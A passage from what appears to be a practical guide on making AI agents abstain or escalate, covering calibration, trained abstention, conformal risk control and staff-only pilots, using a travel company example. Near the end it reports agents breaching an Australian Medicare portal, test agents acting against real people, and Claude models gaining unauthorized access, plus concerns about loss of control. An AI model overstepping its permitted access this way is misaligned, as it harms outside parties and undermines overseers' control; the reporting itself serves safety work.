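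The correction may not carry over to new kinds of question. When Moon calibrated the scores on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another about more obscure facts, the models scored worse at the 75 percent threshold than they would have by always abstaining. When the scores were calibrated on the obscure questions and applied to the first set, the models were only too cautious. If the travel company calibrates its system on package holidays, it should grade a fresh sample of cruise answers before using the same scores for cruises.

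### Training a model to abstain

Mohamadi and colleagues built the penalty into training instead. The model received 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a negative score for an error. On mathematics problems, raising the training penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 percent of all problems, while abstention rose from almost zero to 34 percent.

However, each penalty needed its own model. When the researchers trained one model with several penalties and stated the current one in its prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 points across the range, compared with 34 for the separate models. The travel company would need a model for each of its four tasks, and would have to retrain them when prices changed. Training a model with a high penalty may also be hard. On logic puzzles, a small model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up refusing everything,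 and the company would need a penalty of 24 for its bookings.

The separate models are useful together. Mohamadi and colleagues sent each mathematics problem to the most cautious model first and passed it to a bolder one whenever the model abstained. This chain answered 90 percent of problems correctly, with an average of 1.6 attempts. However, the last model never abstains, so the other 10 percent of answers were wrong. A company that wants safety should stop the chain earlier and send the remaining cases to a person.

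Trained caution can also be fragile. Moon trained a small model to abstain at stated thresholds of 50 and 90 percent. The model answered 31 percent of questions at the 50 percent threshold but only 17 percent at 30 percent, a looser threshold that the training had not included. At 75 percent it answered only 1 percent, but this rose to more than 93 percent when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words." A harmless-looking edit to a prompt could remove this kind of safeguard without anyone noticing.

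A fair comparison of training against an outside threshold has to hold coverage constant, because a model that refuses more questions will make fewer errors even if it refuses at random. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, for three models on three sets of factual questions. They separated how much of each method's benefit came from giving better answers and how much came from better choices about which answers to withhold.

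TruthRL, a leading training method, was no better at choosing which questions to decline than an outside threshold on a strong confidence score, based on whether several sampled answers agreed in meaning. About 84 percent of the questions the TruthRL-trained model declined were ones the original model would have got wrong, and the threshold did equally well. The TruthRL-trained model made fewer errors overall because the training had also improved its answers.

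That suggested training a model only to be accurate and leaving abstention to an outside threshold. With a confidence score read from the model's internal activity, this combination had an error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL on average, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than two other training methods, though it beat TruthRL in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Its clearer advantage is that an outside threshold can produce any coverage, whereas changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining moved coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

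Mohamadi and colleagues got less favorable results for outside thresholds. Whenever errors carried a penalty, their separately trained models scored higher than a threshold on another model's stated confidence. This is compatible with the results of Zhang and colleagues, because stated confidence is often a weak signal and Zhang and colleagues did best with stronger ones. Both studies used small models on questions with checkable answers, so neither shows which method works better for an agent that issues refunds. A company that rents a model over the internet may also have no access to its internal activity, and would have to pay for several sampled answers instead.

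### Separate prompts for answer, confidence and choice

Wu and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no training or graded examples. They split the task into three prompts. The first asked for an answer, the second for the chance that it was right, and the third for a decision based on the stated scores. On hard science questions with a penalty of 8 points, this raised the average score of the six 2024 models from −3.47 to −1.31. Putting the same three steps into a single prompt barely helped.

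Even the improved score was worse than refusing everything. When the penalty for errors was low and answering was the better choice, separate prompts lowered the average score slightly because the models refused too often.

The third prompt has the model multiply and compare numbers, which code does without mistakes. The travel company can therefore keep the first two prompts and replace the third with a threshold applied in code. It would still need graded bookings to check the confidence from the second prompt. This is the most practical arrangement for a company whose error costs differ by task and change over time.

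### How to run the test

A company that still wants to state costs in the prompt should first check that the model responds to them. The test needs a few hundred past cases with known correct outcomes, say 200 bookings, and a copy of the booking system where no action has a real effect.

Every prompt should be identical except for one number, the cost of a wrong booking. Every version should offer the option of passing the case to an employee in the same words, since Moon found that the offer alone can raise abstention by 70 points. The $4 review cost should also stay the same. So should the description of who bears the loss, because Mikaelson and colleagues found that five of nine models chose differently depending on whether the payoff went to a person, to another AI system or to the model itself.

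The company runs each of the 200 bookings in a new conversation at each cost, and repeats the whole set a few times because a model's answers vary between runs. It also runs a version in which the model may not escalate, to measure how often the model is right on each kind of booking and work out how often it should escalate at each cost.

Suppose again that 80 percent of bookings are 99 percent likely to be right and the rest are 79 percent likely. Escalating a weak booking is worthwhile if an error costs more than about $19, while for a strong booking the threshold is $400. The table compares the best escalation rates with those of two models that fail the test. All figures are illustrative.

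| Stated cost of a wrong booking | Best escalation rate | Model that ignores the cost | Model that reacts only to the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | n/a | 10% | 10% |
| $5 | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| $40 | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| $100 | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| $1,000 | 100% | 10% | 60% |

The company then plots the escalation rate against the stated cost. A flat line means the model doesn't respond to the amount. The test needs several costs because comparing only the first row with the $100 row would wrongly suggest that the model in the last column responds to the amount. With real bookings, confidence varies more smoothly, so the best line would climb gradually instead of in two steps. With 200 bookings, a measured rate of 20 percent could be off by about 5 or 6 points either way, so smaller differences between costs may be noise.

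The escalation rate has to rise with the stated cost, but the model also has to escalate the right bookings. If it escalated a random 20 percent at a stated cost of $100, the rate would look perfect, but the average cost would be $4.80 per booking, compared with $1.60 if it escalated the weak ones. The company should check that the escalated bookings have a much higher error rate than the others in the version without escalation, and that the model rarely escalates a booking at $40 and then accepts it at $1,000.

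Two further runs help explain a failure. In one, the company rewords the cost statement without changing the amount. If the rewording changes the escalation rate more than a tenfold change in cost does, the prompt is too fragile to rely on. In the other, the company tells the model how likely each booking is to be right. If the model responds to the cost only in this run, it can do the calculation but lacks a usable estimate of its own accuracy, so the company should work on the confidence score. If the model doesn't respond even then, the company should move the decision into code.

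The company has to repeat the test whenever it changes models, even if the new model is from the same supplier. Switching from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano would have raised the implied threshold by 38 points with the same prompt.

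## Bound the errors that get through with conformal methods

A threshold in code works best with accurate probabilities, but even corrected confidence scores can be inaccurate on a new kind of question. *Conformal methods* only need the score to rank cases. The company tests thresholds on past cases with known outcomes and keeps the least strict one that lets few enough errors through. This guarantees a limit on the average loss across similar future cases. The guarantee holds even if the score ranks cases badly, but the system then escalates more often.

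The approach grew out of *conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s. In the original method, a system gives a set of possible answers, such as "Naples, Italy, or Naples, Florida", and the sets are made large enough to contain the right answer in, say, 90 percent of cases. A booking system has to pick one airport, so it needs a limit on wrong actions instead. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) made such a limit possible by extending the method to other kinds of loss.

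### Conformal abstention step by step

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, used conformal risk control to decide when a language model, Google's Gemini Pro, should answer a question and when it should abstain. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Score each answer. The model answers the question once at its most predictable setting and ten more times with some randomness. The score is the number of extra answers that agree with the first, as judged by the model itself.
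2. Label a calibration set, which is a collection of past questions with known answers. Each of the model's answers counts as right or wrong.
3. For every possible threshold, count the wrong answers that the system would have given. An abstention never counts as wrong.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the count is within the limit. From then on, the system answers only if the score reaches that threshold.

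The limit in the last step comes from the conformal risk control condition:

(*n* × observed loss + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

Here *n* is the number of calibration cases, and the observed loss is the average loss per case at the threshold in question. *B* is the largest loss a single case can cause, and *α* is the highest average loss the company will accept on future cases. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and everything else has a loss of 0, then *B* is 1, and *n* times the observed loss is the number of wrong answers that get through.

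With 500 cases and an *α* of 0.05, the number of wrong answers plus one must be at most 5 percent of 501, or 25.05, so at most 24 wrong answers may get through. Taking 5 percent of 500 would allow 25, one more than the guarantee allows.

Stricter targets need more cases. With an *α* of 0.005, the company needs at least 199 cases even if none goes wrong, because with fewer, 1/(*n* + 1) exceeds *α*. At twenty contracts a year, collecting them would take almost ten years. Until then, the only policy that passes is to send every contract to the lawyer. At an *α* of 0.05, which needs at least 19 cases, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' system abstained on every question when it had only 10 or 15.

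Suppose the travel company grades 500 past bookings and finds 4 errors among the 400 strong ones and 21 among the 100 weak ones (illustrative figures that match the earlier averages). At an *α* of 0.05, acting on every booking exceeds the limit by one error, so the system only has to escalate enough weak bookings to catch one error. At an *α* of 0.01, the limit is 4 errors, so the system has to escalate all the weak bookings. The stricter target is much cheaper, at $1.60 per booking compared with nearly $5. The conformal condition doesn't account for these costs, so the company should work out the cost-optimal threshold first and choose *α* to match.

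### Why past cases have to resemble future ones

The next booking and the 500 graded ones make 501 in total. If the next booking is equally likely to be any of these, the chance that it is an error that gets through is the number of such errors among the 501, divided by 501. The graded bookings include at most 24 such errors, and the next booking can add at most one, so the chance is at most 25/501, just under 5 percent. The full proof also accounts for the threshold's dependence on which 500 bookings the company happened to grade. It compares that threshold with the one that all 501 would have given, which is never stricter.

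This argument holds regardless of the model's accuracy or what its scores mean, but it requires *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration cases and later cases could be shuffled together without changing their statistics. A calibration set of complaints breaks this requirement, because most refund requests don't lead to a complaint. A new fare rule or a model update can also break it.

Related cases also cause trouble, because the company learns less from thirty nearly identical bookings by one traveler than from bookings by thirty travelers. *CORA* (2026), which applies conformal risk control to agents that operate phone apps, therefore recommends keeping all the actions from one task together when dividing the data.

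In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) set thresholds on a collection of mathematics problems called DAPO so that at most 6.5 percent of problems would get a wrong answer, then applied them to Omni-MATH, a harder collection. For the smaller of their two models, the old thresholds rejected nothing, and 9.8 or 12.8 percent of the problems got wrong answers, depending on how much text the model could produce. New thresholds from 300 graded Omni-MATH problems cut these figures to 3.7 and 5.8 percent, without retraining. Customers may also ask different questions from staff, so the company may need new thresholds when it opens the system to the public.

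The labels also have to be right. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had the model judge whether long answers matched the reference answers. They checked 100 of these judgments by hand and calculated from this that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points above the measured one. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes a system that passes doubtful cases to a stronger model or a person and uses that judge's ratings to define the loss. If the judge misses a bad contract clause, the clause adds nothing to the measured loss.

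### A share of all cases or a share of the answers

Suppose the refund system receives 1,000 requests, decides 200 of them itself and gets 40 of those wrong. It wrongly decides 4 percent of all requests, which meets a target of 5 percent. But its selective risk, the error rate among the requests it decides, is 20 percent. The standard conformal condition limits only wrong decisions as a share of all cases.

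*CORA* describes an *α* of 0.01 as ensuring that on average no more than 1 percent of autonomous actions are harmful. But its formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the system holds back. If the agent carries out only a fifth of its proposed actions, as many as 5 percent of the actions it carries out could be harmful.

Chen and Li's results show how large the difference can be. Their score comes from a single attempt at each problem, so it takes less computation than asking the model eleven times. It uses the probability the model assigned to each word or word fragment (*token*) as it wrote the answer, and averages the improbability of the least probable tenth. The table gives results for the larger model, Qwen3-8B, with a target of 6.5 percent of all problems. The length limits are about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Before calibration, the system submitted every answer that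 the model finished. All figures are percentages.

| Problems and length limit | Wrong before | Wrong after | Correct before | Correct after | Still answered | Errors among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, 4,000 | 18.9 | 7.1 | 41.4 | 33.9 | 41.0 | 17 |
| DAPO, 8,000 | 26.4 | 5.9 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 45.0 | 13 |
| Omni-MATH, 4,000 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 29.3 | 16.7 | 22.5 | 26 |
| Omni-MATH, 8,000 | 41.8 | 6.5 | 38.8 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 27 |

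On Omni-MATH at the shorter limit, the threshold stopped about four in five wrong answers but also more than two in five correct ones. The system met its target, but about one in four of the answers it gave users was still wrong. Results were better on programming problems, where calibration at the longer limit cut wrong submissions from 11.8 to 4.8 percent of problems. About 92 percent of submitted programs were correct, so the system still answered about 59 percent of the problems.

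In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticize Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues for limiting errors as a share of all cases, including those the system doesn't answer. They argue that a user can see whether the system answered and wants to know how likely that answer is to be right. The travel company needs the error rate across all cases because it determines the total bill for errors. It also needs the selective risk, the error rate among answered cases, which indicates how far to trust the system's decisions.

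Xu and colleagues start from the share of cases that the system should answer. Suppose a model is right 75 percent of the time and the system answers 80 percent of cases, including 95 percent of those the model gets right. About 89 percent of the system's answers are then correct (0.95 × 0.75 / 0.80). This approach suits a company whose employees can review only a fixed number of cases. However, the proof treats the model's accuracy on the calibration cases as its true accuracy, so with a small calibration set the result is closer to an estimate than a guarantee. Across six sets of questions, an average of 75 percent of the answers their method gave were correct, which was better than the alternatives they tested but far too low for bookings.

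### Selective risk is harder to guarantee

A stricter threshold can never increase the number of wrong answers, but it can increase selective risk. If 5 of a system's 100 answers are wrong, its selective risk is 5 percent. If a stricter threshold removes 20 correct answers and no wrong ones, selective risk rises to 6.25 percent. The standard condition does not work for losses that can rise like this. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the average loss can then come arbitrarily close to the maximum, *B*.

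*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) repairs the guarantee by adding an allowance for how unstable the threshold is. The allowance depends on how far removing one case moves the threshold in the ranking. With 500 cases and a target of 5 percent, if the threshold never moves by more than two places, the selective risk is guaranteed to be at most about 5.8 percent. A score that separates right from wrong answers well tends to give a stable threshold and a small allowance.

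Another solution is to use a pessimistic estimate of the selective risk. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) fixes a list of thresholds in advance and uses the graded cases to calculate a plausible upper limit on the selective risk for each one. The procedure keeps the least strict threshold whose upper limit is below the target, or reports that the target is unattainable if there is none. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so each has to meet a stricter standard than it would alone. The paper's pseudocode leaves out this correction and takes its thresholds from the calibration data, so a company that copies it would lose the proven guarantee.

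Geifman and El-Yaniv's image recognition thresholds came with a guarantee of this kind. They searched for each threshold by repeatedly narrowing the range of candidates, but Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that this search can fail because selective risk can rise or fall as the threshold increases.

Such guarantees require many correct answers. Chen and Li calculate that with ten thresholds and 90 percent confidence, the system needs 44 accepted answers with no errors to certify a selective risk of 10 percent, and 459 to certify 1 percent. On Omni-MATH, only 3 of their 72 attempts to certify a threshold succeeded, all for a selective risk of 30 percent.

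### Bound the average loss in dollars

The same condition can limit the average loss in dollars. The loss for a case is zero if the system escalates it or gets it right, and otherwise it is the cost of the error. *B* and *α* are then in dollars too.

The company's costs of $30 for a wrong payment and $70 for a wrong refusal are averages, so neither can serve as *B*. Suppose the company lets the system decide only small refunds, so that no error can cost more than $500. It has 500 graded requests and will accept an average loss of $2 per request (illustrative figures). The observed losses may then total at most 501 × $2 − $500, or $502. At the average cost of $40 per error, that allows at most twelve errors.

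In this example, the $500 cap uses up about half of the allowance. With 5,000 graded requests, the $500 is spread over more cases, so the observed losses could total $9,502, or about $1.90 per request. A lower cap also allows higher observed losses. If the company limits the system to refunds where an error costs at most $100, the observed losses on 500 graded requests could total $902.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) provides guarantees on the average loss, either over all cases or over only those the system handles, when losses vary in size up to a cap. The second kind of guarantee would suit a company that charges for each automated decision and wants to know the expected loss on each one.

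Errors in legal terms are much harder to bound. Suppose the company knows that no bad clause can cost more than $200,000 and will accept an average loss of $100 per contract, the same as the lawyer's fee. To guarantee that limit, it would need 1,999 graded contracts without an error, about a century's worth.

If the possible loss has no cap, no number of contracts is enough, because *B* is infinite and stays infinite when divided by *n* + 1. Even a thousand harmless clauses can't show that a later one won't be ruinous.

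Choosing a convenient number for *B* doesn't help. If the company enters $200,000 and a hotel later wins $2 million, the guarantee covers only the first $200,000 of the loss. A contract term that limits the company's liability could provide a real cap only if a court would enforce it. Without an enforceable cap, the outright ban on such clauses should stay in place.

### A guarantee on average

The guarantee holds on average, so a particular company's threshold can let through errors at a rate above *α*. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, explains that the average is over the calibration data as well as the new case. If many companies each graded 500 cases and set a threshold with an *α* of 0.05, their average error rate would be at most 5 percent, but some would be above that. If the scores have no ties and 24 errors get through in calibration, the true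 rate for one company will usually be between 3 and 7 percent, with an almost one in two chance of being above 5 percent.

Experiments show the same spread. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the procedure on medical images, with 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 10 percent. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. In Chen and Li's study, 28 of 36 settings met their target on the test problems. Some of the misses may come from chance in the test set. Over 2,000 random splits, the averages for the larger model were 6.41 and 6.31 percent, just below the target of 6.5 percent.

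A company that wants to be 95 percent sure that its own threshold meets the error target can use a stricter limit. With 500 calibration cases and a target of 5 percent, the threshold should let through at most 16 errors instead of 24. The formula for the limit can greatly change how often the system abstains. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tried several formulas with 900 calibration cases and a target of 5 percent. With one of them the system abstained on every question, while with the standard condition it abstained on 32 percent.

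Even when a threshold meets its target, the system can fail some groups of customers badly. Suppose 2 percent of refund requests concern group bookings, and the system gets every one of them wrong. That adds about ten errors to a calibration set of 500, so the threshold can still meet its target if the system does well on other requests. A school could then lose the money for its class trip even though the average error rate is acceptable.

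The company can set a separate threshold for group bookings, but this takes more data. At an *α* of 0.05 it needs at least 19 graded group bookings, and it would have to collect about 950 ordinary requests to find that many. It could also search its records for group bookings, as long as it grades all of them or a random sample. It can't set a separate threshold for each customer, because most customers make only a few requests, or for a kind of case that nobody has thought of.

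An average also does not measure the worst single loss. An average loss of $2 per request can mean losing $500 once in 250 requests, so a company that could not absorb a $500 loss still needs to limit what the system may do.

### Check how much work the system still does

A system that always abstains never gives a wrong answer, so it meets every error target. The company therefore has to check coverage as well as the guarantee.

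Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested their method on puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, given a list of sightings. Gemini Pro got about 12 percent wrong when it answered nearly every question. With 3,200 calibration cases and an *α* of 0.05, the system using a fractional version of the agreement score answered 67 percent of the questions and got 3.5 percent of all questions wrong. With a score based on the probability of the whole answer, it met the same target but answered only 39 percent, because that score depends heavily on the answer's length.

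The plain agreement count was too coarse for general knowledge questions. With *α* = 0.1 and 300 or 800 calibration cases, the system abstained on every question, because too many answers were wrong even when all ten extra answers agreed with them.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in four small models in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. One model, Qwen3-4B, often gave the same answer every time, whether it was right or wrong. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could tell many of these right and wrong answers apart. Given a random wrong answer and a random right one, the classifier gave the wrong one the higher risk 89 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the agreement score. Neither score was best for every model, and combining them usually worked better than using agreement alone.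 The researchers set their thresholds without the conformal correction, and with agreement alone, error rates could be well above a strict target. A conformal threshold on all cases would keep its guarantee on average, but the system would have to abstain more.

If a model gets 30 percent of cases wrong and the target is errors on at most 5 percent of all cases, the system has to abstain on at least 25 percent, however good the score is. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a minimum abstention rate for structured outputs, such as labels and data records, that applies to any conformal procedure. A company whose abstention rate is already close to such a minimum needs a more accurate model to lower it, because a better score can't help much.

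Some conformal methods delete doubtful claims from a longer answer instead of withholding the whole answer. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, note that this can leave the answer incomplete or unhelpful, and that an answer with every claim deleted still counts as factual. Their method instead chooses among complete answers that score well, and they report that it produces more useful biographies and mathematical solutions with the same guarantee. A refund email that omits the deadline for sending documents could cost the travel company as much as one that gets the deadline wrong.

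A company can also set a target for usefulness. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) guarantees a limit on selective risk together with a measure of net value, which adds a benefit for each case the system handles and subtracts a cost for each abstention. If an automated booking is worth $3 to the travel company and an escalation costs $4 (illustrative figures), the system has to handle more than 57 percent of bookings for its net value to be positive. A system that always abstains would lose $4 per booking.

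## Run the system internally first, and know what that shows

The travel company needs several hundred graded refund requests before it can justify a threshold. It could start by letting only its own refund staff use the system. If it instead let the system decide real refunds and graded the results afterwards, mistakes could harm customers.

An employee who catches a wrong decision before the money is paid can stop it for about the cost of an ordinary review, which is $4 at the illustrative prices, instead of $40. Refund staff know the fare rules, so they can also record what the right decision would have been. If the system does badly, a manager can switch it off the same day, and staff can return to deciding refunds as before.

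Waiting also costs money, because the company pays $4 per request while employees decide every refund, compared with $1.12 if the system acted on the strong cases and escalated the weak ones. At 1,000 requests a month, a three-month internal stage costs $8,640 in lost savings. But a system that misreads a new fare rule and gets a whole month's refunds wrong would cost $40,000, so waiting is worth the money if it has at least a 22 percent chance of preventing such a month. For legal terms, waiting costs almost nothing, because the lawyer should review every contract anyway.

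### What other organizations do

The main evidence on current practice comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*, by researchers at UC Berkeley and several other institutions. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents and surveyed people who build them. They focused on the 86 of 306 valid survey responses that described systems in production or in a pilot.

The main users were employees for 52 percent of these systems, external customers for 40 percent, and other software for 8 percent. Only 67 respondents answered this question, so the true share for employees could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 64 percent. Interviewees said they deployed systems internally first because errors there matter less. The survey figure alone doesn't confirm this, since many tools for employees, such as one that helps engineers sort incidents, were never meant for customers.

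In the survey, 68 percent of systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent ran fewer than five. Systems for outside users had especially tight limits, such as fixed sequences of actions and mandatory approval at critical steps. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions, so it matters more that the first users report what goes wrong.

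The sample probably favors careful and successful teams. The researchers began with contacts at large technology companies and recruited survey respondents through AI events, a course and their own networks. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. A company that had opened a chatbot to customers too early and shut it down would not have been among the 86. The data are a year old, and the researchers warn against reading their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

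More importantly, the study didn't compare teams that started with staff against teams that didn't, so the interviews show why people believe in the practice but not whether it works.

In *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) studied 51 AI deployments in 41 organizations, all chosen because they had delivered measurable value. The median productivity gain was 71 percent where the AI handled at least 80 percent of cases alone and people reviewed the exceptions, compared with 30 percent where people approved the AI's outputs.

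This is some reason not to make employees approve everything forever. But the researchers say the difference may partly reflect different tasks, and most of their data came from the companies themselves. Companies presumably let AI act alone on tasks where errors do little harm or are easy to spot, and those tasks may offer larger gains anyway. A study of successes also leaves out the companies that dropped approval too soon and regretted it.

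Expert staff can explain an AI's mistakes as well as find them. In one of the Stanford cases, a logistics company that receives more than 100,000 invoices a year for trailer repairs had its specialists review thousands of the AI's outputs and explain every mistake, on top of their daily work. The company got a record of errors and their causes because recording them was part of the task.

Handing out access alone produces much less. In *Enterprises Contain AI Agents to Balance Risk, Reward* (Shittu, 2026), an executive at Axos Bank describes giving 300 employees an AI agent without a specific goal and getting 300 different results. The bank then cut the group to five to seven people, who refine each agent before others use it. A group that small can keep careful records but will see fewer unusual requests. Axos and the payments company Netevia keep their agents internal for now, while T-Mobile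 already uses AI to help customers with service problems.

### Four ways to limit what takes effect

A company that restricts a system to its staff still has to decide what the system may do for them. There are four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | What takes effect | Failures it can reveal | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Nothing | Wrong decisions on real requests | Faults in carrying out a decision, and customers' reactions |
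| Read-only access | Nothing directly, though staff may act on what they read | Misread records, and access to data the system should not see | Wrong payments, bookings and cancellations |
| Drafts for approval | Whatever an employee approves | Errors that the employee notices | Errors that the employee overlooks, and what the system would have done next |
| Limited permissions | Everything within the limits | Harm from actions that nobody checks first | Failures in cases outside the limits |

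In *shadow running*, the system receives the same requests as the refund staff and records what it would have done, while an employee decides each case as usual. Somebody then compares the two decisions. Suppose the employees get 2 percent of refunds wrong, the system gets 5 percent wrong, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 requests, they will disagree about 68 times. Having an expert examine those cases costs $272 and will reveal about 49 errors by the system and 19 by the employees. On average, both will get one more request wrong, and the comparison will miss it because their decisions match.

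In practice, the employees' errors and the system's may well be related. If both rely on the same outdated policy page, they will agree on every case the page gets wrong. The expert should therefore also check a random sample of the cases where they agree.

Shadow running is particularly useful because the requests come from real customers. A staff member playing a customer is unlikely to think of a bereaved passenger's question, but in a shadow run the passenger's actual email goes to both the system and the employee. This works best when all the information arrives at once. In a conversation, the system might ask a question that the employee did not, and nobody knows what the customer would have answered. Shadow running also can't reveal that the system would pay twice when a connection fails, because the system makes no payments during the run.

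A system with read-only access can look things up for staff but can't change anything. One team in *Measuring Agents in Production* gives this kind of access to an agent that investigates faults in live software. The agent writes bug reports, and engineers decide what to do about them. But read-only access does little to protect privacy, and 69 percent of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data. An assistant that can only read bookings could still put one traveler's passport number into a summary that an employee forwards to another traveler.

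When employees approve drafts, the software should save both the draft and the final version, so that there is a record of errors they fix without reporting. A count of approvals is much less informative, because an employee who approves 99 percent of refunds may have a very good system or may have stopped reading the drafts. Some of the interviewed teams address part of this problem by having a second model score each answer. They send low-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest to experts.

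Of these arrangements, only limited permissions let errors take effect before anyone has checked them. The company could let the system pay up to 20 refunds a day, of at most $50 each, and pass everything else to an employee. The system could then wrongly pay out at most $1,000 a day. These limits belong in the payment software, not the prompt. They should also cap the total for each customer, or the system could pay a $200 refund as four refunds of $50.

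Staff travel is also a useful place to test limited permissions. The bookings are real, but the passenger is an employee who knows whom to tell when the date is wrong. But employees rarely travel as school groups or book travel to a funeral at a day's notice, so the company would learn little about such requests.

### Internal errors can harm outsiders

The case for starting with staff depends on errors doing little harm there, which isn't always true. A chatbot for customers may need to see only one customer's bookings, while a refund clerk's assistant may need to see everybody's. One team in *Measuring Agents in Production* gives its agent the same permissions as the person using it. That rule is sensible for a clerk, but it gives the agent very wide access if the user is the finance director.

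An internal agent can also harm people with no connection to the company. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs one case from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the safeguards typical of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

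OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, nearly eight weeks later, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It emailed the government agency responsible on September 10. The agency's staff saw the message the next day and confirmed the weakness on September 15. Being able to switch off an internal system quickly helps little if nobody knows it has done anything wrong.

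*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government commissioned a review, accepted its 18 recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Even without any harm to patients, the breach created a good deal of work for outsiders and lost OpenAI some trust.

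*Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the agent's task as a test run, so the agent was not a staff tool in the usual sense. A refund assistant with ordinary safeguards and no access to the open internet is much less likely to do anything similar. One breach among billions of runs is little evidence of how often internal agents cause harm, but it does show that internal errors don't always stay internal.

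*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes similar trouble at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. During a test of hacking skills, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests of this kind. Before resuming, it tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design.

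*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because it had overlooked the set of transcripts that contained it.

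These were security tests, in which the models were supposed to attack something, but the configuration mistake could happen anywhere. A travel company that runs its refund system in shadow mode should remove the system's login for live payments, not just tell the model that its payments are simulated. The company should also read the logs every day, because an affected hotel or bank may not know whom to call.

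### When internal use is the riskier stage

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges that models that act against their developers' intentions in some situations are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through external use than through internal use.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will not use a model that advances the frontier internally for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. He worries that AI models could eventually build their own successors without people intervening or understanding the process. He does not think models can do this yet, but thinks they may be able to soon.

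The 14-day wait is an experiment, and it doesn't cover other internal uses. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that even the existing promise achieves very little, because if six more generations of models lie between today and a loss of control, waiting 14 days each time adds only 84 days. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop instead. Neither offers evidence on how much a wait of a given length reduces the risk, but both treat this internal use as dangerous before any customer is involved.

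A travel company faces a milder version of this problem, even though it won't build a successor to its model. If an employee uses the model to rewrite the fare rules page that the refund system relies on, one mistake could affect every refund request. The same goes for a model that grades the company's calibration set. At the illustrative price of $40 per wrong refund, a false rule that affects 500 refunds costs $20,000, as much as a bad contract clause.

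### Low stakes and high stakes

The copywriters' three months with adverts were low-stakes throughout. It would be useful to know whether a model that behaves well there also behaves well when more is at stake.

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), described low-stakes settings in *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021). In these settings, no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behavior over a long period counts. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of notes on the idea, gives a more formal version in which developers keep retraining the model on everything that happened up to one to three months ago, and there is a limit on how much worse any single action can be than a good one.

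Under these conditions, the damage from a new fault can't exceed the limit on one action multiplied by the number of actions before retraining corrects it. The travel company's copywriters review about 200 drafts in three months, so at $5 each the worst total is $1,000. With 3,000 refunds at an average of $40 per error, the total is about $120,000, which is hard to call low stakes even though each error is fairly small. For contracts there may be no limit, since a single clause could bankrupt the company.

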